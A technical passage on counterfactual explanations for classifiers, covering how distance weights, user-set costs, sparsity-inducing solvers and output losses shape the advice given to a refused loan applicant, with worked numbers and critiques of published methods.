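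Under either constant, changing a rare label adds more to the distance than changing a common one. With the correct constant, a switch adds 3.0 MADs if half of people have the label and 6.2 if 6% do. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* points out that the original method therefore "heavily penalized" changes of race for the law students, and might never have revealed the bias if the network had been slightly less biased. A rerun with logistic regression and several explanations per student did reveal it for white students too. The first student would have dropped below average if they had an exam score of 33.9, had a grade average of 2.5, or were black.

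Some features mix numbers with labels. In a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, the field for months since an applicant's last missed payment holds either a number or a code, such as −7 when the question does not apply. The difference between codes −7 and −8 does not represent a month, so Russell's method computes the MAD from the ordinary numbers only and gives each code its own weight. For Bayesian network classifiers, *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) calls the inverse of the standard deviation a sensible weight.

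### Gower distance

Gower distance avoids the zero problem by dividing each numerical change by the feature's range and counting each changed category as 1. With p features and equal weights, it is

d(x, x') = (1/p) · [Σ |xₖ − x'ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ) + number of changed categories]

where the sum runs over the numerical features. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* uses this formula, and *NICE* uses the same terms without averaging them, which makes no difference to which input is closest. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses Gower distance to judge whether counterfactuals written by language models are minimal, and converts ordered categories to ranks so that it can treat them as numbers.

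In Gower distance, a category change always adds as much as moving a number from the lowest value in the data to the highest. In the group of five incomes, the range is £180,000, so £25,000 more income adds 0.14 before averaging. Gaining a guarantor adds 1, seven times as much, however many applicants have one. With MADs and the corrected substitute, gaining a guarantor adds only twice as much as the extra income. Gower distance therefore weights category changes heavily relative to changes in numbers with a long tail.

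The range is also more sensitive to individual values than the standard deviation, because it depends on only two people. If the top earner made £50,000, the income range would shrink from £180,000 to £30,000 and every raise would add six times as much to the distance. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* avoids this by setting the minimum and maximum values by hand. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) lists both the inverse range and the inverse MAD as possible weights. According to *NICE*, the What-If Tool, an interactive program for exploring models, uses the standard deviation.

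### Percentile shifts

A percentile distance measures how many people someone would overtake. If Qₖ(v) is the share of the population whose value of feature k is v or less, the simplest version is

d(x, x') = Σ |Qₖ(x'ₖ) − Qₖ(xₖ)|

Only the order of the values matters, so taking the logarithm of income changes nothing. However, a change across a range where few people fall adds almost nothing to the distance. In the group of five, someone whose income rises from £41,000 to £199,000 overtakes nobody, so the change counts as zero, while someone whose income rises from £24,000 to £31,000 overtakes two people.

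*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proposes two variants. (Recourse is the ability to get a decision reversed by changing one's features.) The one meant for lists of suggestions makes changes harder near the top:

Σ log[(1 − Qₖ(xₖ)) / (1 − Qₖ(x'ₖ))]

Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile adds 0.105 to the distance, and moving from the 90th to the 95th adds 0.693, more than six times as much. The paper prints the fraction upside down, which makes the term for every upward move negative, so minimising the distance would favour the largest rises. Inverting the fraction fixes that but makes the terms for downward moves, such as paying off debt, negative instead. Taking the absolute value of each term fixes both problems.

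The other variant takes the largest percentile shift in any feature instead of the sum. It isn't suited to short explanations, because once one feature has moved by 25 percentiles, every other feature can move by up to 25 without increasing the measure. It is useful for audits because the number is easy to interpret. In one of the paper's experiments, the median young adult had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles under a credit model trained without anyone under 35, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

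By default, both variants assume that a percentile is equally hard to gain in every feature, although the paper suggests an expert could adjust this.

### Does wide variation mean that change is easy?

MADs, standard deviations, ranges and percentiles all describe differences between people. When an explanation serves as advice, using them as weights assumes that a feature which varies widely across the population is easy for one person to change. Age varies widely, but nobody can lower it. Conversely, if nearly all applicants pay by direct debit, that feature hardly varies, but an applicant who doesn't could set one up in minutes. A better guide would be how much one person's values change over a year or two, but a lender with only one application from each person has no record of that.

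Wachter and colleagues used the MAD because x' can reasonably vary a feature that "varies wildly across the dataset" and still count as close; they did not claim that it measures effort. *Latent-CF* (2020), which tests MAD weighting on images, likewise describes it as encouraging changes only to features that vary in the training set. This is a fair argument about staying near realistic inputs, though weighting features separately can't detect an unrealistic combination of them. Wachter and colleagues also interpret L1 as modeling errors in someone's records, but the MAD is the right scale for errors only if features that vary more between people also contain proportionally larger mistakes.

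When the distance is used to measure effort, the weights set an exchange rate between features that applicants didn't agree to. The invented lender's MADs are £10,000 for income and 4 years for time in the job, so a year in the job counts the same as £2,500 of income. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes two hypothetical lenders whose training data differ, so that one equates a year with $5,000 and the other with $10,000. That difference alone could lead them to give the same person different explanations. The paper calls such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's perspective and argues for a measure tied to money, effort or time.

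*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that distances are usually symmetric but effort need not be, since spending $500 is easier than saving it. A MAD-weighted distance gives both changes the same value. Distance can also understate how hard it is to move between ordered categories. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of advising someone with a high-school diploma to get a master's degree, which can score well on proximity and still be impractical. That change might be only two steps on a scale of education levels.

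There is little direct evidence on which scaling matches people's own sense of effort. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, propose four metrics for comparing the popular cost functions and write that nobody had seriously benchmarked these functions before, computationally or with people.

### Costs that people set themselves

The obvious remedy is to ask. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), each person u gets a cost function

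costᵤ = Σ wᵤₖ · costₖ

summed over the features that this person says they can change. The weights come from a ranking of those features or from difficulty scores. If s is the rank, with 1 for the easiest feature and S for the hardest, then

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · ((s − 1)/(S − 1))^α

The developer chooses α, and this choice can change the advice an applicant gets. Suppose the loan applicant ranks debt as easiest to change, then the job, then income, and the weights run from 1 to 7. Budde and colleagues use an L2 cost, but their weights can also multiply MAD-scaled L1 changes. With α = 1, the three weights are 1, 4 and 7, and the closest answer is to clear the debt and add £5,000 of income. With the same ranking but α = 2, the weights are 1, 2.5 and 7, and the closest answer is to clear the debt and add four years in the job.

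In *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024) prove that ranking features by cost isn't enough to choose between explanations. They construct two sets of costs that put four features in the same order. The probability that changing loan amount and age is easier than changing address and income is 0.55 under the first set and 0.32 under the second.

Rawal and Lakkaraju propose asking people many questions of the form "which is easier to change?" and inferring numbers from the answers. Each feature f gets an ease score βf, and the probability that someone calls f easier than g is e^βf / (e^βf + e^βg), which is the Bradley–Terry model. They recovered the scores well in simulations with 5 to 20 features, but did not collect answers from people. They define a feature's cost as −β, which can be negative and so can't be used directly as a weight in a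 distance, though e^(−β) could. Asking which feature is easier to change also doesn't establish how large a change people have in mind, and a £1,000 raise is easier to get than a £25,000 one.

*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) combines the two approaches. It multiplies a feature's percentile shift by 1 − p, where p is how strongly the person prefers to change that feature. A preference of 0.75 reduces the shift to a quarter of its size, and any change to a feature that the person won't change counts as infinite.

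When people set how much a change in each feature counts, the changes they call easy add little to the distance, as intended. But this depends on people knowing and disclosing their circumstances. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* questions whether people can state every relevant constraint, and warns that a lender would invade their privacy if it collected enough personal information to tailor its advice.

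Ruling features out also leaves some people with no acceptable answer. Budde and colleagues tested this on partly synthetic loan data with four changeable features: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. They ran a grid search that accepted only answers at least as likely under the data as the original application. It found a valid answer for 96% of people when all four features could change, 54% when only two could, and 22% when only one could. A faster neural-network solver still reached approval for 99% of people with two features, but only 48% of its answers were as likely as the original, down from 89% with all four. Difficulty weights caused fewer problems than exclusions, but the solver still sometimes recommended changing the feature a person least wanted to change. The researchers simulated all the preferences, so the percentages depend on how often real applicants would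 rule features out.

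## How solvers reach exactly unchanged features

Under L1, the loan applicant's closest approved application leaves debt and years in the job unchanged. A solver that takes small steps can get within a few pounds of this answer and still change all three features. It might return £24,900 more income, £40 less debt and another week in the job. The distance is almost the shortest possible, but the explanation includes two unnecessary changes.

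### Why gradient steps leave small changes

Gradient descent moves each feature against the slope of the objective. With changes measured in MADs, the L1 distance has a slope of 1 for a feature that has risen and −1 for one that has fallen, but no single slope at zero change. Raff and Holt (2026), in *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets*, point out that automatic differentiation, the software that usually computes these slopes, returns 0 there. They study sparse logistic models, so their variables are model weights rather than an applicant's features, but the L1 term behaves the same way.

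Suppose the objective for the loan is λ·(logit)² + Σ|uₖ|, with λ = 1. Its minimum raises income by 1.72 MADs and changes nothing else, though λ is so low that the logit is still 0.625 short of approval. At this minimum, reducing the debt would lower the loss at a rate of 0.75 per MAD but increase the distance at a rate of 1, so the debt should stay where it is. But when the debt change is exactly zero, the software sets the distance's slope to 0, so the gradient comes only from the loss. A gradient step of size 0.01 then cuts the debt by 0.0075 MADs, or £22.50. Later steps undo £7.50 each until the change reaches or passes zero, and then the loss gradient moves it away from zero again.

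Smaller steps leave smaller residues, but the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that this kind of descent rarely produces exact zeros along the way. A tenfold gain in accuracy can also take a hundred times as many steps. Raff and Holt write that Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, does not work well on L1 problems either.

*A subgradient method with constant step-size for ℓ1-composite optimization* (2023) tested a two-variable problem in which the loss and the penalty balanced exactly at zero, much like a tie between two features. The classical subgradient method oscillated visibly even with shrinking steps. The paper's variant did better than ISTA, the standard method described below, so the problem lies in the classical version rather than in all subgradient methods.

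Raff and Holt change the slope at zero. If a variable is already at zero and the loss is less steep there than the penalty, the variable stays at zero. This preserves existing zeros but does not create new ones, so they also set a variable to zero when the loss's slope with respect to it is small enough and doing so barely raises the objective.

Residual changes are common. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi ran an implementation of the 2017 method by Wachter and colleagues on six datasets, and it changed 100% of the numerical features in each. The law-school tables in the 2017 paper give grade averages to only one decimal place, so readers can't tell whether the averages were exactly unchanged under L1.

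### Soft-thresholding

Soft-thresholding deals with the loss and the distance separately. Each iteration starts with a gradient step of size α on the smooth part of the objective, ignoring the L1 distance. It then moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount, which is α times the weight on the distance, and sets any change smaller than that amount to exactly zero. If F is the smooth part and the distance has a weight of 1, the two operations are

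vₖ = uₖ − α·∂F/∂uₖ

new uₖ = sign(vₖ) · max(|vₖ| − α, 0)

The second line gives the exact minimum of ½(uₖ − vₖ)² + α|uₖ|, so the zeros come from solving a small L1 problem for each feature rather than from rounding. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls the whole procedure the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA).

The loan example uses λ = 1 and α = 0.25 and starts from the original application. The logit is 2 below its target, and the slopes of the squared gap are −3.2 for income, 2.4 for debt and −1.6 for years in the job. The gradient step therefore changes the three features by 0.80, −0.60 and 0.40 MADs. Shrinking each change toward zero by 0.25 leaves 0.55, −0.35 and 0.15 MADs.

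| Iteration | After the gradient step (income, debt, job) | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, −0.60, 0.40 | 0.55, −0.35, 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.38, −0.79, 0.19 | 1.13, −0.54, 0 |
| 20 | 1.89, −0.23, 0.14 | 1.64, 0, 0 |
| Limit | 1.97, −0.19, 0.13 | 1.72, 0, 0 |

All three features have changed after the first iteration. As the gap closes, the gradient steps get smaller, but the shrinkage stays at 0.25. Years in the job returns to exactly its original value in the fifth iteration, and debt does so in the twentieth. After that, each gradient step still moves debt about 0.2 MADs away from its original value, but the shrinkage cancels this.

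*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) proves that this method converges steadily if the step is small enough and the smooth part is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. A neural network's loss isn't guaranteed to be strongly convex, so the search may settle in a local minimum. It can still return exact zeros, because the shrinkage does not depend on the model.

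*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a faster version, FISTA, to explain neural networks. FISTA adds momentum, which carries each update further in the direction of the last one. Part of the paper's contrastive explanation method looks for "pertinent negatives", features whose absence keeps an input in its current class. For example, adding a short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 3 turns it into a 5. A pertinent negative is therefore a counterfactual that may only add features.

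The search starts with no change. After each gradient step and shrinkage, it moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. At the end, it picks the iteration with the smallest distance among those that reached another class.

The printed formula shrinks each change by β, the weight on the L1 distance, whereas the standard method shrinks it by β times the step size. If the code follows the printed formula, the effective weight on L1 is β divided by the step size. A β of 0.1 with a step size of 0.01 would then act as a weight of 10, and changing the step size would change the explanation.

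Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *S-CFE*, later tested the contrastive method on a network that classified Boston house prices from 12 features. The method changed 2.99 features on average, and 94% of its answers reached the target class.

### Adding a squared L2 term

The contrastive method uses an elastic net distance, β·L1 + L2², as do Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*. Because the squared term is smooth, the solver handles it with the loss in the gradient step, and the shrinkage step doesn't change. Exact zeros are still possible but require a larger β.

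For the loan, the closest approved applications under the elastic net are:

| β | Income (£000) | Debt (£000) | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared L2 only) | +13.8 | −3.1 | +2.8 |
| 1 | +15 | −3 | +2 |
| 5 | +19 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 15 or more | +25 | 0 | 0 |

With the squared term, each further MAD of income adds more distance than the last. Once income has risen 2.5 MADs, raising it slightly further adds distance at a rate of β + 5 per MAD, while starting to reduce debt adds only β per MAD. Debt stays unchanged only if its smaller effect on the logit outweighs this difference, which happens once β reaches 15. The elastic net therefore changes few features only when β is large relative to the size of the changes, and a value that works for one applicant may be too small for another who needs larger changes.

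In return, the elastic net removes ties. If income and years in the job had equal scaled sensitivities, any split of the change between them would have the same L1 distance, but the elastic net would always divide the change equally. It also handles near-ties better, since a small shift in one feature's MAD moves the answer only slightly.

### Penalising the number of changes

Sadiku and colleagues keep the two-part iteration but replace the shrinkage with rules for other penalties. One is L0. Another is L1/2, which uses the square roots of the changes and so makes several small changes count for more than one large one. Applied to the first gradient step for the loan, with the same weight and step size, the rules give:

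| Penalty | Income | Debt | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| L1/2 | 0.64 | −0.40 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

L1 shrinks every change by 0.25 MADs. L0 removes changes below 0.71 MADs and leaves larger ones as they are. L1/2 removes changes below 0.60 MADs and shrinks large changes less than small ones. L0 and L1/2 are non-convex, so the search can get stuck, because it may remove a change early that the best counterfactual needs.

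Sadiku and colleagues also offer a version with a fixed limit on the number of changes. After each gradient step it keeps the largest changes, up to the limit, and resets the others. They compared this with the L1/2 and L1 penalties, and the mean number of changed features was:

| Data | L0 limit | L1/2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, 12 features | 2.00 | 2.78 | 6.30 |
| Wine, 13 features | 2.00 | 5.40 | 6.73 |
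| Handwritten digits, 784 pixels | 25.0 | 77.4 | 115 |

The first column lists limits that the researchers chose in advance, so the finding is that so few changes were enough. On the housing and wine data, every counterfactual reached the target class with two changed features, and on the digits 99.1% did with 25 changed pixels. On the housing data, the L2 distance was also about the same under all three (2.59, 2.41 and 2.52), so the counterfactuals with fewer changes were hardly any farther from the original input.

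The comparison puts L1 at a greater disadvantage than it appears to. The objective adds a squared L2 distance to the L1 distance, so the L1 column shows results for an elastic net. The objective also rewards counterfactuals that resemble real members of the target class, which pushes the search toward adjusting every feature.

A separate test on linear classifiers suggests that these extra terms, or the solver, explain much of the gap. On the housing data, the L1 version of S-CFE changed 2.44 features, while an earlier method that uses an L1 distance without the squared term and solves a series of convex problems changed 1.13. These features were principal components, though, each a weighted mix of the original variables. Changing one component usually changes nearly all of the original variables, so an applicant could not read the result as a single change.

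### Exact solutions for linear models

For a linear model, a solver can find the closest input without gradient steps. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* does this by writing each change as an increase h minus a decrease g, neither of them negative. The distance is then the sum of all the increases and decreases. Minimising it ensures that no feature has both, because cutting the two by the same amount would leave the input unchanged and shorten the distance. For the loan, the problem becomes

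minimise Σ(gₖ + hₖ)

subject to 0.8(h₁ − g₁) − 0.6(h₂ − g₂) + 0.4(h₃ − g₃) ≥ 2

This is a linear program, and its solution is h₁ = 2.5 with every other variable at exactly zero. The paper's final program prints g + h in the approval condition, where it should have h − g. With g + h, paying off debt would count as taking on more debt.

Categories need another condition because classifiers usually store them as sets of 0-or-1 indicators, one for each possible value, and a solver that treats the indicators as ordinary numbers can return fractions that no applicant could have. Suppose that gaining a guarantor adds 3 to the logit and counts as 2.2 MADs. The applicant's logit needs to rise by only 2, so a plain linear program would return two thirds of a guarantor, at a distance of 1.47. Russell requires every indicator to be 0 or 1 and the indicators for each feature to add up to 1. The solver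 then returns a whole guarantor, which is still closer than the 2.5 MADs of extra income. This raises the logit to 1, which is above the threshold, so the program has to require at least the threshold score rather than exactly that score.

Russell chose this form because he thought the penalised one was unstable. The penalised objective gives an answer close to the target only if λ is large. For the loan, the L1 minimum stops 0.625/λ short of approval, so λ must be at least 62.5 to bring the logit within 0.01 of the threshold. But a large λ turns the objective into a narrow valley along the approval boundary. Any step off the boundary raises the loss steeply, while moving along it towards the sparse answer lowers the distance only slightly.

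In the loan example, this matters even with soft-thresholding. With λ = 1, debt returned to zero in 20 iterations. With λ = 10, a step of 0.25 would overshoot the boundary by more each time, so the step has to be about a tenth as large. The smaller step also shrinks debt less per iteration, so debt takes about 290 iterations to return to zero. A solver that stopped after 100 iterations would recommend more income and less debt, even though the objective is convex and has only one minimum.

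Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with Russell's method on linear models and reported that DiCE's sets of explanations were sparser and closer on two datasets. Russell's solver is exact, but to get a second explanation, his method forbids changes that the first one used, so every later answer is optimal only for a more restricted problem.

The main limitation is that the program needs a score that is linear in the encoded features, as in logistic regression. OCEAN extends exact search to tree ensembles, but exact search is much harder for neural networks. Sadiku and colleagues describe a mixed-integer method for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The method can handle complex networks only by searching a few regions of the input space.

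### Removing changes after the search

DiCE starts each counterfactual from random values and improves it with Adam, so nearly every continuous feature begins away from its original value and would have to reach that value exactly to count as unchanged. DiCE therefore needs to handle sparsity after the search, when it restores continuous features to their original values one at a time until the predicted class changes.

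The clean-up considers only small changes. The threshold for each feature is the smaller of its MAD and the 10th percentile of the nonzero distances from its median. Mothilal and colleagues added the percentile because the MAD can be large for a feature that varies widely. Taken literally, the rule never restores the original value of a feature whose MAD is zero, such as debt when most applicants have none. The clean-up does not apply to categorical features.

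This kind of clean-up works only if the counterfactual passes the decision threshold by some margin. DiCE's hinge loss creates that margin by pushing the logit past the threshold, up to 1. Suppose the search ends with 2.6 MADs (£26,000) more income, 1 MAD less debt and 0.8 MADs more time in the job, which gives a logit of 1. Restoring the original time in the job lowers the logit to 0.68, and then restoring the original debt lowers it to 0.08, so the lender would still approve the applicant with only the increase in income. However, DiCE might keep the other two changes, because they could exceed its thresholds for how large a change it will undo.

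A greedy clean-up pass cannot enlarge one change to make another unnecessary. The L2 answer for the loan changes three features and lies exactly on the approval boundary, so restoring any one of them would get the applicant refused, even though £25,000 more income would be enough by itself. The pass removes changes that are unnecessary given all the others, but it may not find the fewest changes.

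Even so, it can matter more than the distance. Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026), in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, explained a random forest's predictions for 60 cases. Their search uses a lattice, a map of which feature values occur together in real patients, to choose features to alter. It then goes through the altered features from least to most important and restores each one if the prediction stays the same. They switched off parts of the method in turn:

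| Version | Mean features changed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 2.37 |
| Without the proximity term | 2.37 |
| Without the lattice | 3.32 |
| Without the greedy pass | 5.05 |
| Without the lattice or the greedy pass | 7.40 |

The run without the greedy pass also set the sparsity weight to zero, so removing the greedy pass may not explain the whole rise from 2.37 to 5.05. In their abstract, Isa and colleagues call the lattice the primary source of sparsity, but removing it made much less difference.

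We can learn little about L1 from the result for the proximity term, because the term was based on L2 and only helped to rank candidates the search had already produced. Isa and colleagues think the greedy pass made the term redundant. Their explanation is plausible, since restoring a feature also brings the counterfactual closer to the original input. Their version of the 2017 method changed about 62 features, but they gave it a squared L2 penalty, so that result isn't evidence against L1 either.

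### Learning which features to leave alone

FlowCF trains a network to decide in advance which features may change. One network learns to move refused applicants towards similar approved ones, and on its own it changes every feature. A second network then gives each feature a gate g between 0 and 1, and the counterfactual is

x' = (1 − g)·x + g·(the first network's proposal)

A gate of 0 keeps the original value and a gate of 1 accepts the proposal in full. Training penalises invalid counterfactuals, large changes and the sum of the gates. The last term is an L1 penalty on the gates rather than on the changes. The first network then trains again with the gates fixed, so that it learns to reach the target with smaller changes to the features whose gates are open. When FlowCF explains a new case, it rounds each gate to 0 or 1, so features with a gate of 0 stay exactly unchanged. A developer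 can also fix a gate at 0 for a feature such as age.

Averaged over six datasets, FlowCF changed 29% of the numerical features. DiCE, the best of the six competing methods, changed 89% despite its clean-up. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi write that neither L1 terms nor pruning after the search leaves a feature exactly unchanged. This is not true in general, because soft-thresholding and DiCE's clean-up, which restores features to their original values, both leave some features exactly unchanged. None of the competing methods they describe uses soft-thresholding, and S-CFE is not one of those methods.

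FlowCF did worse on categorical features, changing 39% of them compared with 14% for DiCE. On the Adult income data, which has four numerical and eight categorical features, these rates work out to about 4.9 changes per person for FlowCF and 3.2 for DiCE. On the other five datasets, FlowCF made fewer changes in total.

FlowCF's counterfactuals were valid 94% of the time on average, but only 84% of the time on credit-card default data. The sparsity figures exclude the failures, which may well have needed more changes. FlowCF never runs the lender's model when it produces an explanation, so without a separate check some applicants would get advice that does not work.

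### Checking an answer

A short check can remove leftover changes and catch false advice in a counterfactual from any solver. The check starts with a tolerance for each feature, in units the reader would recognise. A single small tolerance for all features can be misleading. Isa and colleagues count a feature as changed if it moves by more than 0.0001. If a feature scaled from 0 to 1 represented a £180,000 range of incomes, that threshold would be £18. Published counts of changed features are comparable only if they use similar tolerances.

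The next step is to return every feature whose change is below its tolerance to its original value and run the model again, since several tiny changes can together change the decision. For the answer of £24,900 more income, £40 less debt and one more week in the job, reasonable tolerances might be £100 for money and a month for time. Resetting the debt and the time in the job lowers the logit from 0.002, just enough for approval, to −0.008, and the lender would refuse the application. Holding those two features at their original values and searching again over income alone fixes this, and gives a rise of £25,000.

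## Output distances for classifiers

If a lender approves applications with a predicted probability of at least 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.51 gets the same loan as one who scores 0.99. An output distance for a classifier therefore only needs to bring x' across the threshold. Moving x' further increases the input distance without changing the decision.

Lenders choose their own approval thresholds, so the output distance has to use the threshold of the lender in question. If this lender approved only at a probability of 0.8 or higher, the logit would have to reach log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 instead of 0, and the applicant would need £42,300 more income instead of £25,000.

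| Probability of approval | Logit | Extra income needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | £25,000 |
| 0.73 | 1 | £37,500 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | £42,300 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | £52,500 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | £82,400 |

No income brings the probability to exactly 1. A search with a target of 1 therefore has to stop short of it, and the choice of stopping point can double or triple the income increase reported to the applicant.

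### Three losses

Let s be the logit and p the probability of approval. The slope in the third column is the rate at which the loss changes as s rises.

| Output distance | Formula | Slope | Where the loss is smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error towards 1 | (1 − p)² | −2p(1 − p)² | No finite logit |
| Squared error towards 0.5 | (p − 0.5)² | 2(p − 0.5)·p(1 − p) | s = 0 |
| Cross-entropy towards 1 | −log p | −(1 − p) | No finite logit |
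| Cross-entropy towards 0.5 | −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p) | p − 0.5 | s = 0 |
| Hinge loss | max(0, 1 − s) | −1 below s = 1, then 0 | Every s from 1 upwards |

Cross-entropy towards a hard label (a target of exactly 0 or 1) has no minimum at any finite logit, because −log p keeps falling as the logit rises. Squared error towards 1 has the same problem. With a target of 0.5, both losses are smallest at the threshold. The hinge loss reaches zero at a probability of 0.73 and remains zero at higher probabilities.

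With the input distance added, the objective has a minimum even when the target is 1, and its location depends on λ. For the same λ, cross-entropy places the counterfactual further past the threshold than squared error does, because its slope shrinks more slowly as the logit rises. At a logit of 2, well inside the approved region, the slope is 0.12 for cross-entropy and 0.025 for squared error.

### Vanishing gradients

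The losses differ most for applicants whom the lender refuses firmly. When the logit changes, the probability changes at a rate of p(1 − p), which is close to zero if the model is nearly certain. Squared error on the probability includes this factor in its slope, while the logarithm in cross-entropy cancels it. For a target of 1, the cross-entropy slope is therefore

(1 − p) / [2p(1 − p)²] = 1 / [2p(1 − p)]

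times the squared-error slope. That is 4.8 times for the loan applicant, whose logit is −2, and about 203 times for someone with a logit of −6.

| Logit | Squared error towards 1 | Cross-entropy towards 1 | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.005 | 0.998 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.185 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.119 | 0 |

The table gives the absolute value of each slope. Squared error is nearly flat at a logit of −6, so a gradient-based solver has very little slope to follow for the applicant furthest from the target output.

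An L1 input distance makes this worse, because it grows at the same rate from the first pound of change. With squared error towards 1 and λ = 5, raising the income by £25,000 gives the lowest possible total, 3.75, compared with 3.88 for the original application. But the first £1,000 adds 0.1 to the input distance and takes only about 0.074 off the weighted loss, so a solver that starts from the original application and takes small steps will return it unchanged. With cross-entropy and the same λ, the first £1,000 takes about 0.35 off the weighted loss, so the solver starts to raise the income.

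Wachter and colleagues reduced this risk by starting each search from several random inputs and keeping the best result. Another remedy is to use the squared gap in logits instead of probabilities, because the slope of the squared logit gap grows with the gap.

The slope of the loss matters only to solvers that use it. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2021) uses cross-entropy as its prediction loss but searches with a genetic algorithm that treats each objective separately. Squared error and cross-entropy towards 1 both fall whenever p rises, so they rank any set of candidates in the same order, and an algorithm that mainly compares ranks should behave much the same with either. Cross-entropy is so conventional for classifiers that Duong and colleagues attribute it to the 2017 paper, which used squared error.

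### Aiming at the threshold

In the diabetes example, Wachter and colleagues used squared error towards a risk score of 0.5, and all three printed explanations gave a score of 0.51. The second woman would reach it with an insulin level of 169.5, and the third with a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. The scores are close to 0.5 because that was the target. With a target of 0 or 1, the same search could have reduced the squared error further by moving the score closer to that target.

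The explanations don't include the women's original scores, so a reader can't tell whether 0.51 is just past the target or just short of it. They are true statements about a score either way. But if a clinic labelled everyone above 0.5 "at risk", a woman who started above 0.5 would still have that label at 0.51.

As with the squared gap on the logit, the exact minimum for a refused applicant lies just on the refused side of the threshold. Setting the target slightly beyond the threshold fixes this.

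Cross-entropy can aim at the threshold too, with a soft target. For a target probability t, the loss is

−t·log p − (1 − t)·log(1 − p)

and its slope is p − t, so it is smallest at p = t. A lender with a threshold of 0.8 could set t to 0.8 or slightly more. The slope of squared error towards the same t is 2(p − t)·p(1 − p), so the ratio between the two is again 1/[2p(1 − p)], whatever the target. The choice of target therefore settles where the loss comes to rest, and the choice between squared error and cross-entropy settles how strongly it pulls from far away. Cross-entropy with a soft target combines a definite resting point with a slope that doesn't vanish for firmly refused applicants.

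Binary cross-entropy with a target of 0.5 has a drawback as an output distance, because it penalises outputs on both sides of the target. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which trains copies of a classifier on its counterfactuals, tried this loss with the counterfactuals labelled 0.5. The loss penalised counterfactuals that lay further inside the favourable region, and the copies did worse than copies trained with a loss designed for the purpose.

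The same symmetry can mislead a search for explanations when features change in discrete steps. Suppose again that finding a guarantor raises the applicant's logit by 3, from −2 to 1. The lender would comfortably approve this application, but a loss centred on a probability of 0.5 gives it the same penalty as a refused application with a logit of −1.

### Losses with a margin

Mothilal and colleagues chose the hinge loss for DiCE because a valid counterfactual only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. Absolute or squared error from a target of 1 keeps penalising an application after it is approved, and they argue that this encourages large changes that make the advice less feasible. The hinge loss has a constant, nonzero slope up to its margin, even for firmly refused applicants, and zero slope beyond it.

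The paper describes the penalty between the threshold and the margin as proportional to the difference between the prediction and 0.5. Taken literally, this would penalise a secure approval more than a marginal one. The paper's formula does the reverse, since the loss falls linearly from 1 at the threshold to 0 at a logit of 1.

For the loan, that margin corresponds to £37,500 more income, which is 1.5 times the increase the applicant needs. Some of the excess is useful because DiCE's clean-up uses it to undo small changes. But the formula's fixed margin of 1 is too small for a lender with a threshold of 0.8, who would refuse an application with a logit of 1 because that is a probability of only 0.73. For that lender, the margin should be at least 1.39.

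The contrastive method of Dhurandhar and colleagues makes the margin adjustable. Its loss for finding a counterfactual is

max(score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ)

where κ is zero or more. The loss stops falling once another class leads by κ. With two classes whose raw scores differ by s, this is max(−s, −κ), and for κ = 1 it equals DiCE's hinge loss minus 1, so the two have the same slopes and the same resting points.

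The method accepts either logits or probabilities as scores, and the right κ depends on which is used. A probability threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a κ of 1.39 on logits but 0.6 on probabilities (0.8 − 0.2). Setting κ to 1 on probabilities would require complete certainty and bring back the problem of the hard label. The slope of the loss also vanishes when the scores are probabilities.

*Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (Stevens, De Smedt and colleagues, 2024) explains predictions about sequences of events, such as the steps in handling a loan application. It adapts an earlier method, REVISE, by replacing the binary cross-entropy with the hinge loss to allow more solutions, since the probability then only has to pass a threshold such as 0.5. Both versions tested in the paper use the hinge loss, so we can't tell from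 the results how much the switch helped.

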